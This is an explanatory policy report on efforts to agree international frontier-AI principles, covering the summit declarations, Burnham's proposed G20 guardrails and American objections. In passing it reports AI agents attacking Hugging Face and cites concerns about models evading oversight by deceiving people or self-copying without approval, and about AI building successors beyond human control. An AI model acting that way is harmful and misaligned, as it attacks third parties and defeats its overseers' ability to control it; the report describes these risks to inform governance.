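# International principles for frontier AI and the obstacles to agreement between Britain, the United States and China

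## Frontier AI and the international declarations made so far

In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" in drawing up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. An honest broker is a third party that rivals trust to report and propose fairly. Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to push for agreement, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

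Hours earlier the American president, Donald Trump, had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, and had repeated that worries about it were a "hoax". Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed their call. So governments disagree about whether to have international rules at all, as well as what the rules should say. But they have been signing declarations on AI since 2023, and any British text will start from those.

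### What frontier AI is and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a contract, while older systems each did a single job. The states that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 chose a similar definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies the term to "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and to some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities.

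Both definitions change as the technology advances. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026, so a promise about frontier AI covers different models each year even if its text stays the same. This is convenient in a declaration but causes difficulty in a law, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it. Legislators who want a fixed threshold usually base it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

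Very few companies can pay for training on this scale. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. Google does a good deal of its AI research in London but is an American company. Britain is therefore a middle power in frontier AI, meaning a state with diplomatic and economic weight that cannot set the terms alone. So are France, Japan, India and every other country that has signed the declarations, except the United States and China.

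### From principle to binding limit

Governments can write the same rule with very different levels of commitment. For example, they might want to be told when an AI model breaks out of the computer on which its developer is testing it.

Britain, the United States and China could agree on a principle, which is a general statement of what states or companies should do, and each could apply it in its own way. For example, the principle might be that developers should inform the authorities promptly of serious incidents. Hardly anyone would object to that, but a breach would be very hard to prove because the developer decides what counts as serious and prompt.

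A technical standard is a detailed, testable specification of how to meet the principle. For incident reporting, it would list the events that count (such as unauthorised access to an outside network), set a deadline of perhaps 72 hours, name the office that receives the report and specify the logs the developer must keep. An auditor could use the standard to determine whether a company complies, although compliance may be voluntary.

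A binding limit is a restriction that a state accepts as a legal obligation to other states. For example, a treaty clause might forbid each party to let a developer on its territory put a model back into service after a listed incident until the other parties have received the incident report. A government that knowingly let a developer break this rule would be breaching its obligation to the other parties, so they would want a way to find out. Diplomats use the term "verification" for the means by which one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement.

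These wordings are only illustrations. The closest the summits have come to the rule is a tentative principle from Seoul in 2024, where leaders listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps that their scientific cooperation "may include". The phrase appears in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), in which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces all the texts of that summit.

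### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's declaration lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It says that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The signatories made much more modest commitments for themselves. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international network of research on frontier safety, continue their discussions, and develop "respective risk-based policies" at home. Their central promise on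 frontier AI was to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide whether to act. They also recognised that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". These qualifications probably explain much of why both the United States and China were able to sign.

South Korea and Britain chaired the follow-up in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on the science of AI safety. On the second day ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer Ministerial Statement. China signed neither document.

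The leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks, and said they wanted them to form an international network. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, or AISI. The leaders also took note of safety commitments from the companies.

The ministers went into more detail than the signatories of any other summit text. They described two capabilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without human approval. They said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Agreed thresholds can serve as the basis for a technical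 standard, and if the work had gone as the ministers hoped, governments would have had testable proposals to consider by early 2025.

### Paris and New Delhi

France and India organised the Paris summit of February 2025. Its statement called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, wider access to the technology and less market concentration. It also called for AI to be sustainable "for people and the planet", to have good effects on work, and to come under better coordinated international governance. The thresholds from Seoul were not among the priorities. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed on the day, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later total of 64 signatories, including the Vatican and the African Union Commission. The most tangible results were an observatory of AI's energy use under the International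 Energy Agency and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI.

China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the occasion to attack heavy regulation. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. That criticism may be fair, but it is awkward that Britain now offers to broker a global agreement nineteen months after staying out of one.

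India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and nearly everybody signed its declaration. The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, gives 88 countries and international organisations as of 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries by name, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries listed include the United States, China, Britain and Russia.

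The declaration signed at India's summit contains very little about frontier AI. It is short, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never "frontier", "risk" or "safety". Most of it concerns access to computing, skills, energy use and the spread of AI to poorer countries, which are serious subjects and the ones India had chosen for the summit. The signatories "take note of" some charter, platform or playbook six times, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges something without promising to act on it. The Bletchley Park declaration had repeatedly used "resolve". The one paragraph on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks "that enable innovation".

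The United States and China have both signed two of the summit texts, in 2023 and 2026. The first let each country judge for itself what was appropriate, and the second required almost nothing of either. China did not sign the most specific text in the series, the ministers' statement in Seoul.

Four summits are too few to establish that declarations become less specific as more countries sign them. Each host chose its own theme, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. These factors may explain the differences between the declarations as much as the number of signatories does. But Britain wants a declaration at least as specific as Seoul's, signed by the countries that signed in New Delhi, and no summit has yet produced one.

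The next summit in the series, the Geneva AI Summit, will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside a yearly conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for telecommunications, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", so safety is back on the programme, at least in name. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of the preparations. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo reported. The Geneva summit falls about five months before G20 leaders are due in Manchester, so Britain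 could use it to try out its text, or the two meetings could compete for attention.

### How the G20 works

Burnham has chosen the G20, a different forum from the AI summits. The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and has brought national leaders together since 2008. It consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Факти ICTV's *Коли саміт G20 2026 року* (2026), a Ukrainian guide to the next meeting, cites the host city's figures that members account for about 85% of the world's economic output and 75% of its trade. The G20's membership matters more for a negotiation about frontier AI, because it includes both countries with frontier developers and is far smaller than the UN's.

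The G20 has no charter and no permanent secretariat. Its presidency rotates among the members each year, and the country that holds it hosts the meetings, proposes the agenda, circulates the drafts and chooses the guests. Most of the bargaining happens in the months before the summit, when officials called sherpas, who each negotiate on behalf of a leader, go through the draft until nobody objects.

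The G20 works by consensus, so a single determined member can hold up a sentence. But consensus is a custom, and members have sometimes gone around it. In November 2025 South Africa, then in the chair, issued a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg although the United States had boycotted the summit. A G20 communiqué is a political statement that parliaments do not ratify and courts do not enforce. If G20 leaders endorsed a set of AI principles, a country that broke them would risk its reputation but would not breach a legal duty.

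The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and hands it to Britain in December. The American summit comes at the end of that term, on 14 and 15 December, at Trump National Doral, a golf resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) set out the arrangements on 23 November. The summit was still ahead in early December, when Trump said that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, would probably send an official instead of attending. Britain therefore has no Miami communiqué to build on yet, about AI or anything else.

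TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025) reported that Trump, when announcing the venue, said the summit would be about "eliminating burdensome regulations, unlocking affordable energy and pioneering new technologies". AI would come under the last item on this agenda, and deregulation is the first. Florida International University is holding a public forum on 11 December that will touch on trade and AI, but it is a side event and does not bind the leaders.

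The Miami summit also shows how much a presidency can do. The United States has not invited South Africa, a full member with which it is in dispute, or the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who is drafting the programme, wants a "concentrated group" after the G20 had grown into "basically the G100". Britain takes over the same powers over the agenda, guests and drafts in 2027. It can make sure that leaders discuss frontier AI, but it cannot make Washington or Beijing accept wording that either opposes.

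### The incidents of 2026

The general worry of 2023 had become more concrete by the time Burnham spoke. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers worldwide. Governments were also dealing with the breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

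The Journal reported that loss of control over AI systems and warnings from people inside AI companies had made AI a major topic at the General Assembly in September. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to address the Security Council. None of the four summit declarations required a company or government to report either incident to another state.

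## The British proposal for one set of global principles

Burnham made his offer in broad terms in September and added detail ten weeks later, when he gave evidence to a committee of MPs. By early December 2026 the British plan consisted of a speech, four short principles, a promise of technical standards and a date for a summit.

### The speech to the General Assembly

Burnham's *PM speech at UNGA* (2026), which the government published on 22 September, commits Britain in one sentence to "work towards agreeing" a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI. The purpose is to secure "the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness", and to make AI development safe. Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker on shared problems in general, and picked frontier AI as the place to start. Most of the speech was about other subjects, including Russian disinformation,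 the cost of living and climate change.

Burnham did not specify what governments need access to, but he probably meant the models themselves, before their public release. Britain already has special access to American models through AISI, according to former cabinet minister Darren Jones, cited in LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. LBC also reported that British officials had told AI companies they expect full visibility over new models, and had threatened legislation to get it. A government that can examine a new model early has time to warn banks and hospitals about what an attacker could do with it. Early access is a more modest aim than slowing the technology down, and Burnham's later principles did not include a pause or a cap on training compute.

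He cited the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as a model for the method. He said countries had agreed principles and each had applied them at home "in a way that was right for them". Letting each government apply a shared text in its own way can work for principles, but it works less well for technical standards, because an auditor in Tokyo can rely on a London colleague's test only if both use the same method.

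The approach should appeal to reluctant governments because it needs no treaty or new international body. Other parts of the speech were less suited to Britain's role as a broker. Burnham said that "elected governments" must take the fundamental decisions about AI, which seems to exclude China, even though the deal needs its agreement. He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, and welcomed a Norwegian proposal for global rules but had not signed it.

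### The warning from the AI Security Institute

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons' specialist committees. Liam Byrne, a member, asked him about companies that had begun to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham answered by quoting from a letter that had arrived the day before. The letter was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

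De Zoete and Burnikell make some claims in the letter much more firmly than others. They state as fact that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and they see evidence that this speeds up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go, and they do not know whether it will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Their overall judgement is that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, which they qualify with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain".

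The letter is more definite about the weakness of current safety techniques. It says they have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also states that no known method fully ensures that a model acts as its developer intends, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a short German summary of a report by the broadcaster ntv. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports the letter's point that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. If that is right, a government that waits for proof will act late, which is probably the letter's best argument for agreeing rules in advance.

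AISI has measured the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, that by February it was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. These measurements don't show that a model can design its successor, because it can become better at hacking without gaining that ability.

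METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied AI research more directly, inside Anthropic, and found that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, summarises the study and the reaction to it. Some critics said Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version that readers could not check it. Others thought the gains were explained by the company's spending on computing, which was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Anthropic's progress does seem to have sped up, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI doing the research and how much from buying more chips, so the letter's "highly uncertain" seems fair.

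Politico reported that the letter came about because Burnham had asked AISI to write down its most acute concerns in time for the hearing. The Greek article *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, on enikos.gr, gives an extended account of Politico's report. AISI is part of the government, so the prime minister was quoting advice he had commissioned from his own officials. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and two directors who wanted only to please him would probably not have hedged so much.

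A few days before the hearing, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits. One of Politico's sources said the attack convinced Burnham that things had become serious. The government took some services offline. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, that there was no evidence of stolen personal data, and that payments were continuing. The authorities had not yet identified the attackers, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

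Burnham added that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown of the reports, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* pointed out. If investigators confirm that the DWP's attackers used AI, the attack will be a serious case of people misusing the technology, but it will provide little evidence about whether AI systems are about to escape human control.

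### The four principles

Burnham told the committee that Britain would take four principles into its G20 presidency. He wants the leaders to adopt them in Manchester, as part of an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the official wording in a single sentence and calls the principles "guardrails". It places a "core principle" above all four, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

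The first guardrail is that "AI does what we want", and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". To meet it, a developer would have to test whether a model follows instructions, monitor the model while it works, and keep a reliable way of stopping it. A government would need staff who can judge whether the developer has done this, and probably a legal power to order a stop. Burnham has not explained who "we" are, and the developer, its government and the public may want different things from the same model.

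He has also promised to work for human control "at every level" of AI development, the Associated Press reported, but did not say how much automation this would allow. For example, if an AI system designed its successor's training and a researcher approved the plan but could not understand it, a company lawyer could argue that a human was in control, and an engineer could reasonably disagree.

The AISI letter makes this guardrail harder to apply. If no known method fully ensures that models act as their developers intend, no frontier developer can fully meet the first principle today. Governments could treat it as a goal, which would commit developers to very little, or make it a condition for building more capable models, which would come close to a binding limit.

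Agreement is fairly easy to get on the principle that humans should keep practical control of AI development. The Hyperdimensional essay supports laws worldwide to ensure this, even though it considers the debate about recursive self-improvement extreme and oversimplified. It also objects to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since developers have long worked that way. The principle does not specify how much of this work a company may automate, so negotiators would have to decide.

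On transparency, Burnham wants a world in which "governments and the public are told about the risks" and developers are "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". Developers would have to publish what they learn about a model's dangerous capabilities and report when a model does something it should not. Each government would need an office to receive these reports and a procedure for warning other countries.

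Burnham has not said what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or said whether the duty covers models that a company uses only internally, which is where AI-driven research would happen. His government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is more specific. It would require essential services, such as energy and water suppliers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would bring tougher fines for those that break the rules.

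An international version must also specify which governments companies have to inform about incidents. After an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face, an American company might have to inform every G20 government, or only its own, which could then withhold the report from the others. Some in the industry doubt that companies will volunteer much information. Stuart Harvey, the head of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

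The third guardrail, which Burnham calls independent verification, is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". He means that outsiders would check on companies. None of the four principles provides for states to check on each other. A developer would have to give the experts access to its models, records and staff. Governments would have to decide who qualifies as an expert, or do the checking themselves. Burnham has offered companies AISI's help with evaluations, and offered other countries its expertise.

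The word "can" leaves the terms of the checks open. Burnham has not said whether developers must submit to a check before they release a model, who chooses and pays the experts, or what happens when a developer fails. METR's study of Anthropic suggests how much these terms matter. METR's staff had extensive access, but Anthropic's deletions left outside researchers arguing about what the staff had found. Under Burnham's wording, Anthropic could claim to have met the third guardrail while its critics complained that it had breached the second.

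The last guardrail covers both benefits and misuse. Its aim is that "the public can be confident AI is a force for good, not harm", with the technology "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors". Politico described the emphasis on benefits as an attempt to avoid dwelling only on catastrophe, and Burnham told MPs that it was not "all doom". Governments could meet the aim on benefits by paying for medical research. Developers would have to screen their customers and make models refuse dangerous requests to keep AI from bad actors.

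This is the vaguest of the four. The public can be confident in an unsafe product, and G20 members have very different ideas of who counts as a bad actor. A company cannot take back an openly released model from a criminal who has downloaded it, so a strict reading of the last clause would end the open release of powerful models. Burnham has not said whether he wants that.

### The King's ten principles

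Four days after the hearing, on 4 December, King Charles III received executives from AI companies at Buckingham Palace, where a second set of British AI principles was published. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises conferences on international affairs, published the ten principles for "responsible development", which grew out of a meeting the King had held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the palace, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon did too, and calls the principles the "Dumfries House Principles for AI".

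Burnham's four principles are the British government's opening position for talks between states. The ten are guidelines that the companies helped to draw up for themselves, and The National noted that they are not meant to shape future regulation. The two sets are easy to confuse because both call for human control and transparency, and because Burnham mentioned the King's September meeting in his UN speech and the palace event in his evidence to MPs. A Whitehall official told Politico that the momentum for the King's events came largely from the King himself.

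The ten principles go further than the government's in places. They acknowledge "potential existential risks" and call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Under one of them, developers and the businesses that deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Burnham's guardrails do not mention responsibility for harm. If a court or regulator applied the principle of shared responsibility, it could cost companies a great deal, which may be why they were happier to see it in a voluntary text.

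The palace event is some evidence that large American companies will publicly associate themselves with wording similar to Burnham's, but not that the American or Chinese governments will.

### From Miami to Manchester

Some people in the British government expect to proceed in two stages, according to enikos.gr's account of the Politico report. In the first, Britain would seek agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. The AI companies could largely oversee these standards themselves, and many of the standards are already under discussion or in development. In the second, governments would negotiate a formal global agreement on regulation, which Politico expected the United States, China or both to resist.

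The order makes practical sense because companies can adopt a standard without waiting for a treaty, and they know more than most governments about how their models work. The American government has also shown that it will accept this kind of arrangement. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a White House accord that requires them to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. British standards could specify what those auditors should look for.

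But standards that companies oversee themselves would not satisfy Burnham's third guardrail, which calls for independent experts. Britain would have to add outside checks to the first stage or leave them for the second, when agreement is much less likely. If the second stage never happened, the Manchester Compact could amount to industry standards signed by 19 national leaders.

AISI is responsible for starting the first stage. The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, told Politico that the standards would take years to develop.

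The Miami summit is unlikely to settle much. British officials plan to promote the four principles in private conversations there and expect Burnham to have a chance to speak publicly about AI. Politico's sources did not expect a separate session on technology at the summit, which the war in Ukraine would probably dominate. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, predicted something very general, such as a speech, with detailed talks only in 2027.

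According to Black, the sherpas usually settle the framework of what leaders will try to agree at their first two meetings, the first in December or January and the second in March. Britain therefore has about three months after Miami to get frontier AI into that framework in terms that both Washington and Beijing can accept. The rest of the year is for bargaining over the text. The leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK.

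One official who knew of the discussions told Politico that Britain would need to build something like a coalition of the willing, which usually means a group of states that goes ahead without waiting for the rest, as Ukraine's European supporters have done. A coalition would be much easier to assemble than a consensus of the whole G20, but Britain would have to give up the "single set" of global principles. Without the United States and China, the coalition would also include the home governments of hardly any frontier developers.

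### Objections and the government's replies

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a great deal more work. A person familiar with the preparations told Politico that Burnham and his team had worked on them over the weekend before Monday's hearing, which might explain why they lacked detail. Some officials suspected that Burnham just wanted something newsworthy to announce during a 90-minute appearance.

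Burnham's allies reject this criticism. A senior official said that Burnham makes major interventions only on subjects he cares about and has thought about deeply. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary until the summer, said that the government had discussed an AI-centred G20 presidency before Burnham took office in July. Byrne adds that a parliamentary report published a fortnight before the hearing had set out many of the same principles. The ideas therefore predate the weekend in which Burnham's team wrote them down, which makes the charge of opportunism look weak. But none of these replies adds any detail to the proposal, so the criticism that it is thin still stands. AISI's proposals on standards would be the first real answer to Clement-Jones.

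An MP from Burnham's own Labour Party criticised the British approach more harshly, calling it a mess and saying that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20. The MP spoke anonymously and cannot know what two foreign governments think. But the complaint is plausible, because Politico also found that few people knew what form the compact would take.

The proposal may be vague for tactical reasons, since a detailed text published in December would give Washington something specific to reject. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reported that G20 ministers have already endorsed an American text this year, the Carolina Principles, which favours avoiding new AI regulators. Private talks may well be the better way to begin, but they cannot stay vague for long if the sherpas fix the framework by March.

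Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to respond would be too late, but then named that month as the date for the agreement. AISI's figures support his concern about delay. If the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about fivefold in the year between the hearing and the Manchester summit.

Burnham proposes to begin international work as soon as Britain takes over the presidency and finish it at Manchester. Meanwhile, AISI would test models for companies and help other governments. At home, the government has set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It has also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These measures could make British services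 harder to attack well before November 2027. But they would not give Britain control over how a company in California or Hangzhou develops its next model, so Burnham needs the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments.

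## The American case against international rules

The Trump administration has opposed international rules for AI since its first weeks in office, and it has better reasons than the president's talk of a "hoax" suggests. Its officials argue that rules slow innovation and protect large companies, that restraint would help China, that rivals could capture an international regulator, and that AI policy belongs to elected national governments. They have also accepted some control over AI at home.

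### The statements from Paris to New York

JD Vance set out the American position at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He wanted the most powerful systems to be built in the United States with American chips, and other countries to choose America as their partner.

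Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI and don't strangle it, so he did not reject international rules altogether. He also acknowledged that his approach did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges (2025) quotes this line with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

The American position had hardened seven months later, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to Axios (2025), he said the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI or to govern it worldwide. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that he also called existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects,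 an "ideological fixation". He repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States signed that summit's voluntary declaration.

The administration took its case to the G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Beforehand, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development" (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, calls this a procedural argument because it opposes bodies that could write rules, not any particular rule. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan points out that governments cite its language when they act at home. Canada had signalled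 that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety, but the ministers endorsed the American text, the Carolina Principles.

Trump made the same case more loosely to the General Assembly three weeks later, but conceded that "every major new technology brings challenges, and superintelligence is no exception", The Journal reported. He uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. In a social media post the same month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press. Burnham later called his own four principles "guardrails", a term that probably won't help him win support in Washington.

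### Innovation and large companies

Vance's economic argument was that regulation hurts small developers most, because a large company can pay for lawyers and auditors while a startup may give up. He said the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, burdens smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs", leading some to block European users instead. He was therefore suspicious of established companies that ask for safety rules, and said governments should check whether such a rule would benefit the public or the company. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try a new technology without prior official approval.

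The large American AI companies increasingly ask for global coordination on safety, and it is reasonable to suspect that self-interest is part of the reason. Some of them would gain from a rule that made every competitor buy the kind of audits they already pay for.

But the GDPR is a poor guide to what rules for frontier AI would cost, because it applies to small firms as well as large ones. A rule with a high threshold of training compute would apply only to companies that can afford enormous training runs, not to the students and startups that Vance wanted to protect. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year, so negotiators would have to raise it from time to time.

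The broader claim about innovation is harder to answer. If a safety review delays a useful model by two months, patients and businesses lose two months of its benefits. Vance gave no estimate of that loss, and supporters of rules rarely give one either. The loss would depend on the rule. A cap on training compute could delay models a great deal, whereas a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours would cause almost no delay.

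### The lead over China

When Trump signed an accord with American companies on 29 September 2026, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Vance had made the security argument in Paris, where he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, and promised to block them.

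An agreement could also restrain the United States more than China, even if its terms were the same for both. An American company that broke a limit would risk exposure by its employees, reporters and the courts. Foreigners would find it much harder to discover a breach in a Chinese laboratory, particularly if the Chinese government wanted to hide it. The United States could therefore lose its lead by keeping to limits that China secretly broke.

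This argument is strong against restraint by one country alone and against shared limits that nobody can check, but much weaker against shared limits that both sides can check. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, made this point at the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that countries may not trust each other and that agreements therefore "need to be verifiable". He added that researchers were working on hardware and software to verify them, so the tools did not yet fully exist.

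A lead in AI also doesn't protect a country from its own models. American companies were ahead in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trump doesn't seem to regard every shared restraint as a defeat. According to the American account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes.

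Most of Burnham's principles would do little to reduce the United States' lead. Outside checks are the most likely exception, because an inspector with access to a model might copy it or learn how its developer trained it. The US government would therefore want a say in who the inspectors were.

### Control of an international body

American officials also distrust the institutions that would administer international rules. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical essay, notes that Trump has called global governance a form of "coercion and dominance". Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so the United States, which builds most frontier models, has no more say than a country that builds none. Developing countries form the majority, and China has many partners among them. A regulator that answered to such a majority could demand access to American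 models or write standards that favoured Chinese products.

International bodies can also take on work that their founders did not intend. Bessent, the treasury secretary, argues that projects on climate change have drawn the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank away from their main economic responsibilities, as Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports. A body set up to collect reports of AI incidents might similarly move on to political bias or the energy use of data centres.

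Governments can reduce these risks when they design an institution. The International Monetary Fund weights its members' votes largely by the size of their economies, and the United States has enough votes to block the most important decisions alone. The G20 decides by consensus, which gives the United States something close to a veto. Burnham has not proposed a regulator, so the fear of capture applies much more to a UN body than to his plan.

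The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that American absence makes capture of global AI governance more likely. When the United States stayed away from the 2025 Johannesburg summit, the other members adopted a declaration that referred to "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI, and Beijing's account of AI governance met less resistance. The essay warns that Washington could become "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker".

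That warning is overstated for a declaration like Johannesburg's, which no court enforces and American developers can ignore. It is more convincing for the laws of large markets. The United States did not agree to the GDPR, yet Vance complained in his Paris speech about its effects on American companies. Foreign governments can regulate products sold to their citizens even if the United States boycotts a negotiation.

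### Decisions by elected governments

Kratsios's case at the Security Council was about sovereignty as well as efficiency. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, he argued that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies. In New Delhi he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control". A supporter said in the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* that there is no way the UN is going to dictate American AI policy.

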